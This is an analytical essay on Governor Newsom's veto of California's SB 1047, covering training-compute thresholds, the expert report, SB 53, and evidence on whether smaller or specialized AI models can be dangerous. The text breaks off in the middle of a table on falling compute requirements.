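# Newsom's veto critique of size-based AI thresholds, the California expert report, and the definitions in SB 53

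## SB 1047's size test, the veto and what followed

Senate Bill 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have put safety duties on companies training the largest artificial intelligence models. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote it, and the Legislature passed it at the end of August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill covered models based on how much computation and money went into training them, and Newsom (2024) objected in his veto message that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He asked three outside experts to help determine how the state should regulate the most advanced models. Their report came out in June 2025, and that September he signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, which also uses computation to determine who must comply.

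Much of the dispute turns on one number, 10^26, so it helps to know what it counts and how anyone arrives at it.

### Training compute

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts step by step as it works through training data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication or addition. People easily confuse this total with FLOP per second, the speed that chip makers quote. SB 1047 used both measures. Its threshold for models was 10^26 operations in total, and it defined a "computing cluster" as networked machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full capacity, would need a million seconds, or about twelve days, to reach 10^26 operations.

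For language models there is a shortcut. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the model makes a forward pass, in which it computes a prediction, and this takes roughly two operations per parameter. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change to reduce the error, and this costs about twice as much. As Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, set it out, the sum is six operations per parameter per token:

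training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Take a model with 400 billion parameters (4 × 10^11) and 15 trillion training tokens (1.5 × 10^13). Multiplying the two gives 6 × 10^24, and six times that is 3.6 × 10^25. The same sum for a much smaller model and a larger one gives a sense of the scale:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Position against 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
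| 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | about 1,200 times below |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | a little over a third of the way |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | a fifth above |

These are close to real cases. The shortcut gives 3.8 × 10^25 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A fuller calculation that includes the extra computation for long texts gives 4.06 × 10^25, and Erben and colleagues consider that gap small enough to recommend the simple formula in most situations. At the bottom of the range, *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists Tri-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, at 9.3 × 10^22. This is somewhat more than the shortcut gives, presumably because the listed size is rounded down.

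The formula counts only the parameters that are active for a given token, which in a "mixture-of-experts" model are only some of the total. Trinity Large, listed in the ÜberWeb table, has 400 billion parameters but only 13 billion active ones, so training it on 17 trillion tokens took only 1.3 × 10^24 operations. Two models with 400 billion parameters can therefore differ nearly thirtyfold in training compute. The trillion-parameter case in the table above assumes that all the parameters are active.

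Later stages of training add to the total. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies the same formula to fine-tuning, in which a developer continues training a finished model on more data. For reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on its own scored attempts, the paper adds one forward pass to generate each attempt and another to compare it with a reference model, for a total of about ten operations per parameter per token.

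The other way to calculate the number is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run, and the share of peak speed they achieve, typically 20 to 60 percent. Nvidia's H100 chip peaks at about 10^15 operations per second. At 40 percent utilization, the 16,384 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B would need about six months to reach 10^26 operations, and 100,000 H100s would need about a month. The first installation of 100,000 H100s, built in Memphis by Elon Musk's company xAI, reached that size in July 2024, weeks before the Legislature voted.

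Erben and colleagues report that the two methods agree to within a factor of two even when an outsider has to guess some of the inputs. An error of that size could determine whether the trillion-parameter model crosses the threshold, but it would not affect the result for the 7-billion-parameter model. Developers know their own inputs, so their estimates can be much more accurate. Both methods are in routine use. *Thomson* (2026) follows the European Union's guidance on each and puts its larger model at 4.6 × 10^23 operations. A developer can also apply the formula to planned figures before training starts, which mattered for SB 1047 because several of its duties began at that point.

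### Which models the bill would have covered

SB 1047 used the term "covered model" for the models it would have regulated. Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a newly trained model was covered if its training both used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and required computing power costing more than $100 million. The developer was to make a reasonable assessment of that cost from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training, so a company that owned its chips could not avoid coverage by recording a lower cost. Salaries and data purchases did not count toward the $100 million.

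SB 1047 set lower thresholds for fine-tuning a model that was already covered. The result counted as a separate covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Fine-tuning the 400-billion-parameter model from the table with 3 × 10^25 operations would not have produced a covered model, because the starting model was not covered and the combined total of 6.6 × 10^25 operations was below the main threshold.

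Which of the two main conditions was stricter depended on the price of renting chips. Under the same assumptions about the H100 as before, one chip does about 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, which cost $100 million at $1.44 each. At any higher price, a run that crossed the compute threshold would also have crossed the cost threshold, so the cost condition would have made no difference. At a lower price, the cost condition would have been the stricter one. Newer chips tend to make each operation cheaper, so the cost condition would probably have decided more cases over time.

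In *SB 1047* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed an earlier version of the bill, from March 2024, that had no cost condition. It covered any model above 10^26 operations, as well as any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform similarly on commonly used benchmarks. A cheap model that performed as well as the largest ones would therefore have been covered. The benchmark clause was gone by August, so the bill that reached Newsom was more purely a size test than the one senators had debated in the spring.

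The test also covered few models, if any, at the time. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, the earliest model with a compute estimate above 10^26 is xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, five months after the veto. Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed that threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If the threshold had stayed the same, the bill would have covered almost no models at first and a fast-growing number later.

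Accounts of the test differ. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the expert report that followed the veto, describe SB 1047 as using the monetary cost of training, with a threshold of $100 million, and they offer it as an alternative to laws that count operations. That is half the test. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53* (2025), names both conditions, Newsom referred to both in the veto message, and the enrolled text settles the point. The slip does little damage to the experts' reasoning, since they class money and compute together as measures of cost. (The Assembly committee makes a slip of its own, giving SB 53's threshold in one passage as 10^26 operations per second, which is a speed.)

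### What the state could have changed

The bill required the Government Operations Agency, part of the state's executive branch, to revise two of the definition's four numbers by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

| Condition | Starting value | From 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, new model | more than 10^26 operations | agency sets it by regulation |
| Cost, new model | more than $100 million | fixed, apart from inflation |
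| Compute, fine-tuned model | at least 3 × 10^25 operations | agency sets it by regulation |
| Cost, fine-tuned model | more than $10 million | fixed, apart from inflation |

When setting new compute thresholds, the agency would have had to consider how much computation was used for covered models that looked reasonably likely to cause severe harm, the thresholds in federal rules, and input from academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the new thresholds. If the agency missed the deadline, the starting values would have stayed in force until it acted. The dollar amounts would have been adjusted for inflation starting a year earlier, in 2026.

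Raising the compute threshold would have worked as expected, but lowering it would have had much less effect because a model still had to cost more than $100 million to be covered. At $3 per chip-hour, and with the same chip as before, $100 million buys about 4.8 × 10^25 operations. Hardly any model below that level would have come into scope even if the agency had cut the threshold to 10^24, and the 400-billion-parameter model in the table would still have been excluded. The agency also could not have replaced compute with another measure, such as performance on a test of dangerous skills. The Legislature would have had to pass a new law to change the cost requirement or the measure. The agency's power to adjust the threshold therefore could not have addressed Newsom's concern about small models, whether or not that concern was justified.

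### What coverage required

The bill's scope mattered to companies because developers of covered models had many duties that other developers did not. Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down completely, and write and publish (with redactions) a safety protocol that included testing procedures. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", meaning mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or comparably grave harm. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. From 2026 the developer also had to hire an outside auditor every year. A senior officer had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the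 company had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state Attorney General. If a violation caused injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the market cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model at the bill's $100 million threshold, those maximums would be $10 million and $30 million, in addition to damages.

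### From the veto to SB 53

Newsom's criticism of the size test came with a commission to find something better founded. The three people he approached were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of the state's Supreme Court; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. By December 2024 they were signing as co-leads of a body with a long name, in the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models' *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024). The main dates are these:

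- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The same day the California Governor's Office, in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), announced that Li, Cuéllar and Chayes would help the state develop "workable guardrails", starting from an empirical analysis of where frontier models were heading.
- 18 March 2025: the Working Group released a draft report and asked for public comment, as the California Governor's Office announced in *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025). More than 60 submissions came in.
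- 17 June 2025: the final report appeared. The California Governor's Office, in *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025), set the release against a proposal then before Congress for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.
- 29 September 2025: a year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53. The California Governor's Office, in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presented the law as building on the report's recommendations.

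## What the veto message argues and whether it holds

Only a few sentences of Newsom's short veto message concern the size test. He described the key question as whether to set the threshold by a model's cost and computation or to judge "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors." He then made five claims that call for different remedies, though they are easy to mistake for a single argument.

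| Subject | What Newsom wrote | What it would call for |
|---|---|---|
| Small models | "Smaller, specialized models" may prove as dangerous as the largest, or more so | A wider law |
| Public reassurance | Covering only the largest models could create "a false sense of security" | A wider law, or none |
| Basic functions | Strict standards reach "even the most basic functions" of a large system | A narrower law |
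| Deployment | The bill ignores high-risk settings, critical decisions and sensitive data | A different kind of law |
| Evidence | The bill lacks the backing of "an empirical trajectory analysis" | Research first |

Press reports conflicted on whether Newsom thought the bill too broad or not broad enough. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) contradicts its own headline in its first sentence, which reports that Newsom found the bill "insufficiently broad". Fortune (2024) reported that he thought it too broad. In the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

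Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wanted safety protocols and severe consequences for bad actors, and thought a California-only approach might well be warranted. He based the veto on the bill's design, not on a view that the risks are imaginary or that only the federal government should deal with them. But he proposed no alternative design in the message, such as a lower threshold, a test of capabilities or a list of dangerous uses.

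### Small models as a reason for a veto

Newsom wrote that small models "may emerge" as dangerous, a forecast for which he gave no example, mechanism or source. Ashwinee Panda, one of the few people to praise the point at the time, suggested a mechanism: distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Panda expected dangerous abilities to appear in small models as more people copied the technique. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, quotes Panda's remark in a line-by-line reply to the veto.

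Even if the forecast was right, a law on large models would not necessarily be a bad one. If a state inspects only its large dams, and a small dam above a town turns out to be just as dangerous, the state should inspect the small dam too. It would have reason to stop inspecting the large ones only if the inspections themselves did harm.

The same reasoning can be put as an inequality. Let B be the harm from large models that the law would prevent, C the value of the innovation it would discourage, and F the harm that would follow if the law made people complacent. The law is worth having if

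B > C + F

The danger from small models exists with or without the law, so it has no term of its own. It matters only through F, because complacency about small models can do more harm if they are more dangerous. Newsom therefore needed either C or F to be large.

Newsom asserted that a law covering only large models could give the public a false sense of security. Voters and legislators might think they had dealt with AI and put off a law on small models. This could happen, but he offered no evidence that it would, and his own record that month fits badly with the worry. The California Governor's Office counted 17 AI bills that he had signed in the previous 30 days, on subjects such as deepfakes, watermarks and training data. Each left most of the risks from AI unaddressed, yet he did not suggest that a watermarking law, for example, would give anyone a false sense of security.

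Gary Marcus, a scientist who has written a book attacking the AI industry, criticized the veto, but his comments lend some support to the worry. He said in KQED's *California Blinks* that amendments had weakened the bill and that its value was mainly symbolic. A symbolic law is the kind most likely to reassure people without protecting them. Marcus still thought the veto sent a worse signal, that companies could cause chaos and probably nobody would make them fix it.

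The bill's effect on innovation was probably the larger consideration for Newsom. Twelve days before the veto, he told a San Francisco audience that he feared a "chilling effect" on AI development and did not want the state to lose its lead in the field (Bloomberg, 2024). The veto message mentions innovation in a clause added to the sentence about small models. Read literally, the sentence means that small models would curtail innovation, but he presumably meant that the bill would.

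But concern for innovation conflicts with concern about small models, because a law that covered small models would burden far more developers. Supporters had defended the size test on this ground. In MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, an account of the June 2024 amendments, Wiener argues that concentrating on well-resourced developers leaves startups "free to innovate without any new burdens." Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, told readers that the law would not apply to them unless they reached the bill's cost thresholds or ran a very large computing cluster. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Wiener added the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning in August for the sake of open-source developers. The bill's supporters knew that a size test would miss some risks, but they accepted this to leave small developers alone.

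Mowshowitz looked at share prices for evidence of how much the bill would have reduced innovation. On 17 September, the day of the "chilling effect" remark, the bill's chances on the prediction market Polymarket fell from 46 to 20 percent, and he saw no substantial movement in technology stocks. He also saw no major movement on the first trading day after the veto. This is some evidence against a very large effect, but the test could easily miss a smaller one. If the bill would have taken 1 percent off Nvidia's value, a 26-point fall in the bill's chances should have raised the share price by about a quarter of a percent, which would be indistinguishable from ordinary daily movement. The share prices of giant companies are also weak evidence about startups.

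Mowshowitz did not believe that Newsom meant what he wrote about small models, and thought a broader bill would have been even more likely to be vetoed. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom he quotes, agreed. Newsom's argument could be sound even if he was insincere, but the legislative history gives some reason to doubt his sincerity. He had months to ask for the bill to cover small models, yet Wiener told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with his own office while the bill went through the Legislature.

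Newsom might have done better to argue from timing. Hardly any model would have met the bill's thresholds in the first year, so a year's delay would have sacrificed little protection if it led to a better law, though in September 2024 nobody could count on getting one.

### One rule for both complaints

Wiener's jibe is less damaging than it sounds, because a law can be too narrow and too broad at once. To the extent that size is a poor proxy for danger, a size test will miss some dangerous small models and catch some harmless large ones. Moving the threshold only trades one error for the other, since a lower threshold catches more dangerous models but also many more harmless ones. A rule that tracked danger more closely could reduce both errors.

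The bill's first version went some way towards such a rule. Its clause on benchmark performance would have covered cheap but capable models, and it exempted a model from most of the safeguards if the developer made a "positive safety determination". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a developer could do so if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability, allowing for a margin of safety and for later modifications.

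Even this version would have answered only half of the complaint about small models, because it addressed their size but not their specialization. The clause referred to commonly used benchmarks, which mostly test general abilities. A small model built only to design proteins would score badly on them, or might not be testable on them at all, however dangerous it was.

Both provisions disappeared during the summer. Industry groups and other critics worried that the benchmark clause would come to cover smaller models, and MultiState reports that Wiener removed it in June and added the $100 million cost condition. Mowshowitz called this a severe weakening in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. He cited a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that 10^26 operations already cost about $70 million, or $110 million on older chips. At the lower price, $100 million buys about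 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the new condition would have raised the real threshold by about 40 percent before the law took effect. In September, Newsom objected to a narrowness that resulted largely from Wiener's June concession to the bill's critics.

Later that month, the bill lost its exemption for harmless models, by then called the "limited duty exemption". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), gave two reasons for removing it. One came from the California Chamber of Commerce, which called the exemption a catch-22 because a developer had to certify a model before training it, when there was nothing to test. That criticism was only partly fair, since the March version also let a developer train a model under safeguards and certify it afterwards based on tests. The committee's other reason was that the bill assumed models above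 a certain size were inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them. This reasoning relies on the assumption that critics of the size test disputed. The committee also acknowledged in the same analysis that models trained with 10^26 operations "may end up being completely harmless", and that a model trained with a tenth of that might one day cause a critical harm. Legislators had thus seen both of Newsom's objections three months before he made them, and had responded by letting an agency revise the threshold.

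### What the bill would have reached

Newsom's complaint about basic functions is inaccurate if he meant that the bill regulated functions. The final text, which AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces, applied the safety duties to training and releasing a model. A shop that used a covered model to answer customers' questions would have had none of these duties. Mowshowitz made this point and added that a law organized by function, unlike SB 1047, would burden basic functions.

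The law firm Pillsbury had already made a fairer version of this criticism, correctly warning clients that the bill would apply to all large-scale models "regardless of the potential for harm". A company that spent $150 million and more than 10^26 operations on a model for generating cartoons would have had to write a safety protocol, hire an auditor every year and file statements of compliance. The ban on release would not have affected the company, because its model would have posed no unreasonable risk of mass casualties. The remaining objection is the cost of the paperwork. Newsom called the standards "stringent" and the Assembly committee called them "not onerous", but neither estimated the cost.

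The bill also addressed more of the risk from smaller, specialized models than Newsom implied. A developer's protocol had to cover the risks of "post-training modifications", a term that included fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. If someone could cheaply turn a covered model into a specialist in breaking into industrial control systems, for example, the original developer would have had to consider that risk in advance. The only small models the bill left out entirely were those that a developer trained from scratch or built on a model below the thresholds.

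### High-stakes decisions and catastrophic misuse

The complaint about deployment concerns a different harm from the one SB 1047 was written to prevent. For example, a hospital might use a small model to decide which patients to treat first. If the model ranks them badly, people suffer. How badly they suffer depends far more on the setting, the decision and the data than on how much computation went into training, so it makes sense to put duties on the hospital.

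Someone who wants a model's help with a biological weapon will not register as a deployer in a high-risk environment, and a rule about permitted uses will not stop someone who already intends mass murder. The developer, before release, is the last party that can reliably intervene. Mowshowitz similarly argued that rules about use cannot prevent catastrophes, because once a capable general model is public, people will use it for whatever it can do. If they can download it, the developer has no control over how they use it.

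Some cases fall in between, such as a model that helps to run a power grid. The bill counted mass casualties or $500 million of damage caused by a loosely supervised model as a critical harm, but only if a human who did the same would have committed a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. An ordinary malfunction could have qualified only under the vaguer category of comparably grave harms. Newsom had found a real gap here, but lowering the size threshold would not fill it.

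The distinction also shows that his forecast is ambiguous. If "dangerous" includes bad decisions about patients or loans, small models were clearly dangerous already in 2024, so the forecast was unlikely to be wrong but had little to do with the bill. If it means capable of contributing to mass casualties, the forecast is directly relevant to the bill and needs evidence. Newsom compares small models with those "targeted by SB 1047", which suggests the second meaning, but his next paragraph, on critical decisions and sensitive data, fits the first.

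Others had raised the deployment complaint before Newsom. Roll Call quotes a 15 August letter in which eight California Democrats in Congress said the bill was "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios" at the expense of demonstrable risks such as disinformation and deepfakes. This is a reason to pass laws on deepfakes, and Newsom signed several. It is hard to see why a law on weapons of mass destruction should also have to cover them. Since Newsom accepted that the state must guard against catastrophe, rules on deployment could have supplemented a law like SB 1047 but not replaced it.

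They might also have cost small companies more. Dean Ball, a policy writer quoted by Mowshowitz, pointed to California's contractors, who already had to document all their uses of generative AI under an order from Newsom. Samuel Hammond, another commentator, read the message as a request for a bill covering every model, and predicted that SB 1047's opponents would regret rejecting the narrow one. Representative Nancy Pelosi thanked Newsom for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia". The policy researcher Miles Brundage noticed that this didn't match Newsom's criticism of the bill for excluding small models, since its drafters had intended that exclusion to spare small companies.

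### Objections to the threshold before the veto

Fei-Fei Li, one of Newsom's three experts, is the critic who matters most for what came next. She had attacked the bill in Fortune on 6 August, in *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm...* (Li, 2024). She objected that developers would be liable for misuse they could not foresee, and that a mandatory "kill switch" would scare people away from building on open models. She discussed the size test in only one paragraph, where she called the threshold "arbitrary" and complained that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes.

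She worried that the threshold would cover too much. Academic models fell below it, she wrote, but universities would come under the law if the country invested more in public-sector AI. She described the bill as covering models that used a certain amount of computing power *or* cost $100 million. If either condition were enough, university labs would eventually exceed the compute threshold as chips got cheaper. But by August a model had to meet both conditions, so a university would have had to spend more than $100 million on computing for a single model. That is possible, but a university with that budget could probably also afford to hire an auditor.

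She did not argue that small models are dangerous. Her complaint was opposed to Newsom's, and they agreed only that nobody had tied the threshold to measured danger, which was true.

Her article drew quick replies. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, disagreed with her in the same magazine nine days later, in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024). Marcus told her in an open letter, *Dear Fei-Fei*, that her account did not match the bill and that she offered too little as an alternative. Two days before the veto, Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) listed the kill switch and the range of developers covered among the provisions that opponents had misdescribed. The bill's text supports its defenders on the kill switch, since the shutdown duty extended only to models that the developer controlled.

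### The demand for evidence

Newsom did not explain what he meant by an "empirical trajectory analysis". Presumably he meant a study of how AI capabilities have grown with computation, money and time, and of where that growth is likely to lead. Wiener replied that some of the leading minds in AI had helped craft the bill, and that any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis was "patently absurd". His office cited the support of Bengio and of Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer. Their support is good evidence that the danger deserved a law, but it does not show that 10^26 was the right threshold. The number matched one in an executive order by President Biden. It was roughly ten times the computation used to train any model then in existence, according to the Assembly committee, so nobody could have tested a model of that size for dangerous abilities.

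Newsom was therefore right that the threshold rested on extrapolation, but his forecast about small models did too, and from less evidence. He had told the San Francisco audience that he was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical. By that distinction, a danger that "may emerge" is hypothetical.

Newsom's demand for evidence is also in tension with his veto of a bill that would have produced some. SB 1047 required developers to test covered models for the ability to cause critical harm, and to record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Mowshowitz asked how a governor who wanted to regulate by risk could not want to know what the models could do. Newsom also demanded that any framework "keep pace with the technology" without addressing the agency's power, though limited, to revise the compute thresholds.

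Newsom sought the evidence from Li and the two other experts instead. The California Governor's Office described their task as an analysis of "frontier models and their capabilities and attendant risks". It did not ask them to look at small, specialized models.

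## Evidence on the danger of smaller and specialized models

Newsom's phrase "smaller, specialized models" combines two properties that often don't occur together. A protein-design model is specialized and may be useless for anything except proteins. R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, falls far below SB 1047's threshold but can write code, solve mathematics problems and hold a conversation. The bill would have covered neither model, but the harms they could do differ so much that evidence about one is a poor guide to the other.

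### A drug-design model redirected towards poisons

The best-known evidence on specialized models is a 2022 experiment discussed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 53. Researchers changed a drug-design model to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it. Within six hours, the model had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents, including new molecules that the committee described as potentially deadlier than known ones.

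The researchers worked at a small drug-discovery company. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* mentions a bit of programming, open-source data and a 2015 Mac. That computer might manage at most 10^13 operations per second, or about 2 × 10^17 operations in six hours. SB 1047's threshold was nearly 500 million times higher. The estimate covers only running the model, but even if training it took a thousand times as much computation, the total would still be hundreds of thousands of times below the threshold. A threshold low enough to cover this model would also cover much of the software in a university chemistry department.

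A very small model can therefore point towards something very dangerous, but how much it would help anyone is less clear. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a recent review of computational drug design, distinguishes what the experiment showed from what it did not, which press accounts tend to conflate. The experiment showed how easily someone can redirect such a model and how many candidates the search then turns up. It did not show that the new molecules are toxic, because software only predicted that they would be deadly and nobody made or tested any of them. The researchers also did not check whether a chemist could make them.

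*A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022), a critical reply to the experiment, complained about the specter of AI inventing chemical weapons "as if we didn't already have enough of them". This seems largely right. Anyone with the skill to make an untested compound could presumably make a known one, and would have much better reason to expect it to work. Making the compound is the step that stops most people. New compounds might still matter to governments, since controls on chemicals rely partly on lists of known ones, but that is a smaller worry than 40,000 new weapons would be.

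The committee put the experiment in a section on the risks of frontier models, but it doesn't belong there, because the drug-design model was neither large nor general and the bill under discussion would not have applied to it. The experiment is better evidence for Newsom's forecast than for Wiener's bill, though it supports only the claim that small specialized models can have dangerous uses, not that they are as dangerous as the largest general ones.

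### Protein and genome models

Biology has larger specialized models, which borrow the methods of language models but train on the building blocks of proteins or the letters of DNA instead of words. The company EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, which generates proteins, in 2024. Its developers put the training of the largest version at about 1.1 × 10^24 operations. The Arc Institute and its partners announced Evo 2, which works on genomes, in 2025. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, which works out to 2.2 × 10^24 operations by the usual shortcut. The costs below assume the same chip and efficiency as in the earlier examples, at $3 per chip-hour.

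| Model | Domain | Training compute | Distance below 10^26 | Approximate cost of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3, 98 billion parameters | Proteins | 1.1 × 10^24 | about 90 times | $2 million |
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | Genomes | 2.2 × 10^24 | about 45 times | $5 million |

Both models are far below SB 1047's compute and cost thresholds. Biological models would need dozens of times more training compute before the bill covered them.

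Biden's executive order had already treated biological models separately. It set a threshold of 10^26 operations for general models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. ESM3 and Evo 2 both exceed the biological threshold by a factor of ten or more. SB 1047 used only the general threshold. Newsom could have asked Wiener to add the biological one, which would have placed no burden on ordinary software startups.

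A lower threshold of 10^23 operations on protein sequences would have had the same weakness as the threshold of 10^26 on text, since neither number measures danger. Most of what these biological models do is ordinary, useful science. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) argues for testing biological models before release, with priority for abilities that could contribute to large-scale harm such as a pandemic. Such tests don't depend on a model's size, but they need people who can design and run them, and many biological models come from university laboratories with no staff for this work.

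The danger of these models depends as much on who uses them as on what the models can do. A protein or genome model outputs a sequence, which is a string of letters. The user has to know what to ask for, recognize a promising answer and get it to work in living cells, where many designs fail. A trained biologist with a laboratory might get a good deal out of such a model, while someone without training would probably get very little. The forecast is therefore most plausible for a small group of people who are already dangerous, to whom a specialized model could well matter more than a chatbot that mostly explains things they know.

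### How much the laboratory still matters

General chatbots raise the opposite worry, that they could help people who know almost nothing. The Assembly committee also described an MIT classroom exercise in which students tried to find out whether chatbots could help untrained people cause a pandemic. Within an hour the students had a list of candidate pathogens and written instructions, though nobody in the class had to carry the instructions out.

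Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that missing step in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience, and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory. The participants worked alone, without instructions or guidance on which materials to use, on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The others had only the internet.

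In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the internet group. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial had too few successes to detect a moderate effect on completion, but other results suggest there may be one. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks and tended to get further through the procedures. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the evidence, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised the chance of success in a typical task by a factor of about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74, which would mean AI lowered the chance, to 2.62. A large effect is therefore unlikely for the models of mid-2025, but a modest one is quite possible. The result may not hold for the much stronger models released since.

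The trial used some of the largest models available, so it can't show what small ones do and bears only indirectly on Newsom's forecast. If good advice on every step got few novices through the work, a specialized model that offers only a design should get even fewer through. The trial also weakens his comparison of small and large models. In mid-2025, a small biological model and a giant chatbot may have been about equally dangerous in a novice's hands because neither helped much.

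### General models below the threshold

For general models the evidence on size is more direct. R1's base is DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion active parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The shortcut gives

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

which is 30 times below 10^26. Epoch AI estimates 4.0 × 10^24 for the version of R1 from May 2025, in line with some further training on top of the base.

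Newsom's own experts, Bommasani and colleagues, count R1 among the world's most capable models, listing it as a frontier model of March 2025 beside OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok-3. They also list QwQ-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with only about 32 billion parameters. By the shortcut, a model of that size would need about 520 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, or about 35 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 used. The Assembly committee also named R1 as a frontier model, in a paragraph explaining that frontier models are generally the ones that take the most computation to train. R1 fell far below the threshold in the bill the committee was analyzing.

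Epoch AI's data make it possible to compare compute with performance. Its Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score.

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142 |
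| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out half a year after Grok 4 and roughly matched it on the index with about 1/85 of the estimated compute. Grok 4 is well above the threshold, and Kimi K2.5 is far below it. This is the clearest case in the data of what Newsom predicted, with the major limitation that the index measures general ability, not danger.

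Grok 4 may make the comparison look more favorable than it should, since it seems to have gained little from its enormous training run. GPT-5, released a month later, did at least as well with perhaps an eighth of the compute. It also exposes a different problem with a size test. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, GPT-5 was below 10^26 operations when it came out, even though it was OpenAI's flagship model. The estimate is speculative and could easily be wrong by enough to put GPT-5 above that number. Still, a rule meant to single out the leading models should not leave it unclear whether GPT-5 is covered.

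### Falling compute requirements

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, through better data, better designs and better training methods. Suppose that a capability needs C operations today and that the requirement falls by a factor of r each year. After t years it needs

C / r^t

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a capability that took 10^26 operations will take about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. By then, a threshold fixed at 10^26 will miss many models with the capability it was meant to catch.

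In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated the real rate using language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute requirement halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. The table applies these rates to a capability whose compute requirement starts at the threshold.

| Time to halve | Yearly fall | Needed after one year | Needed after two years |
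|---|---|---|---|
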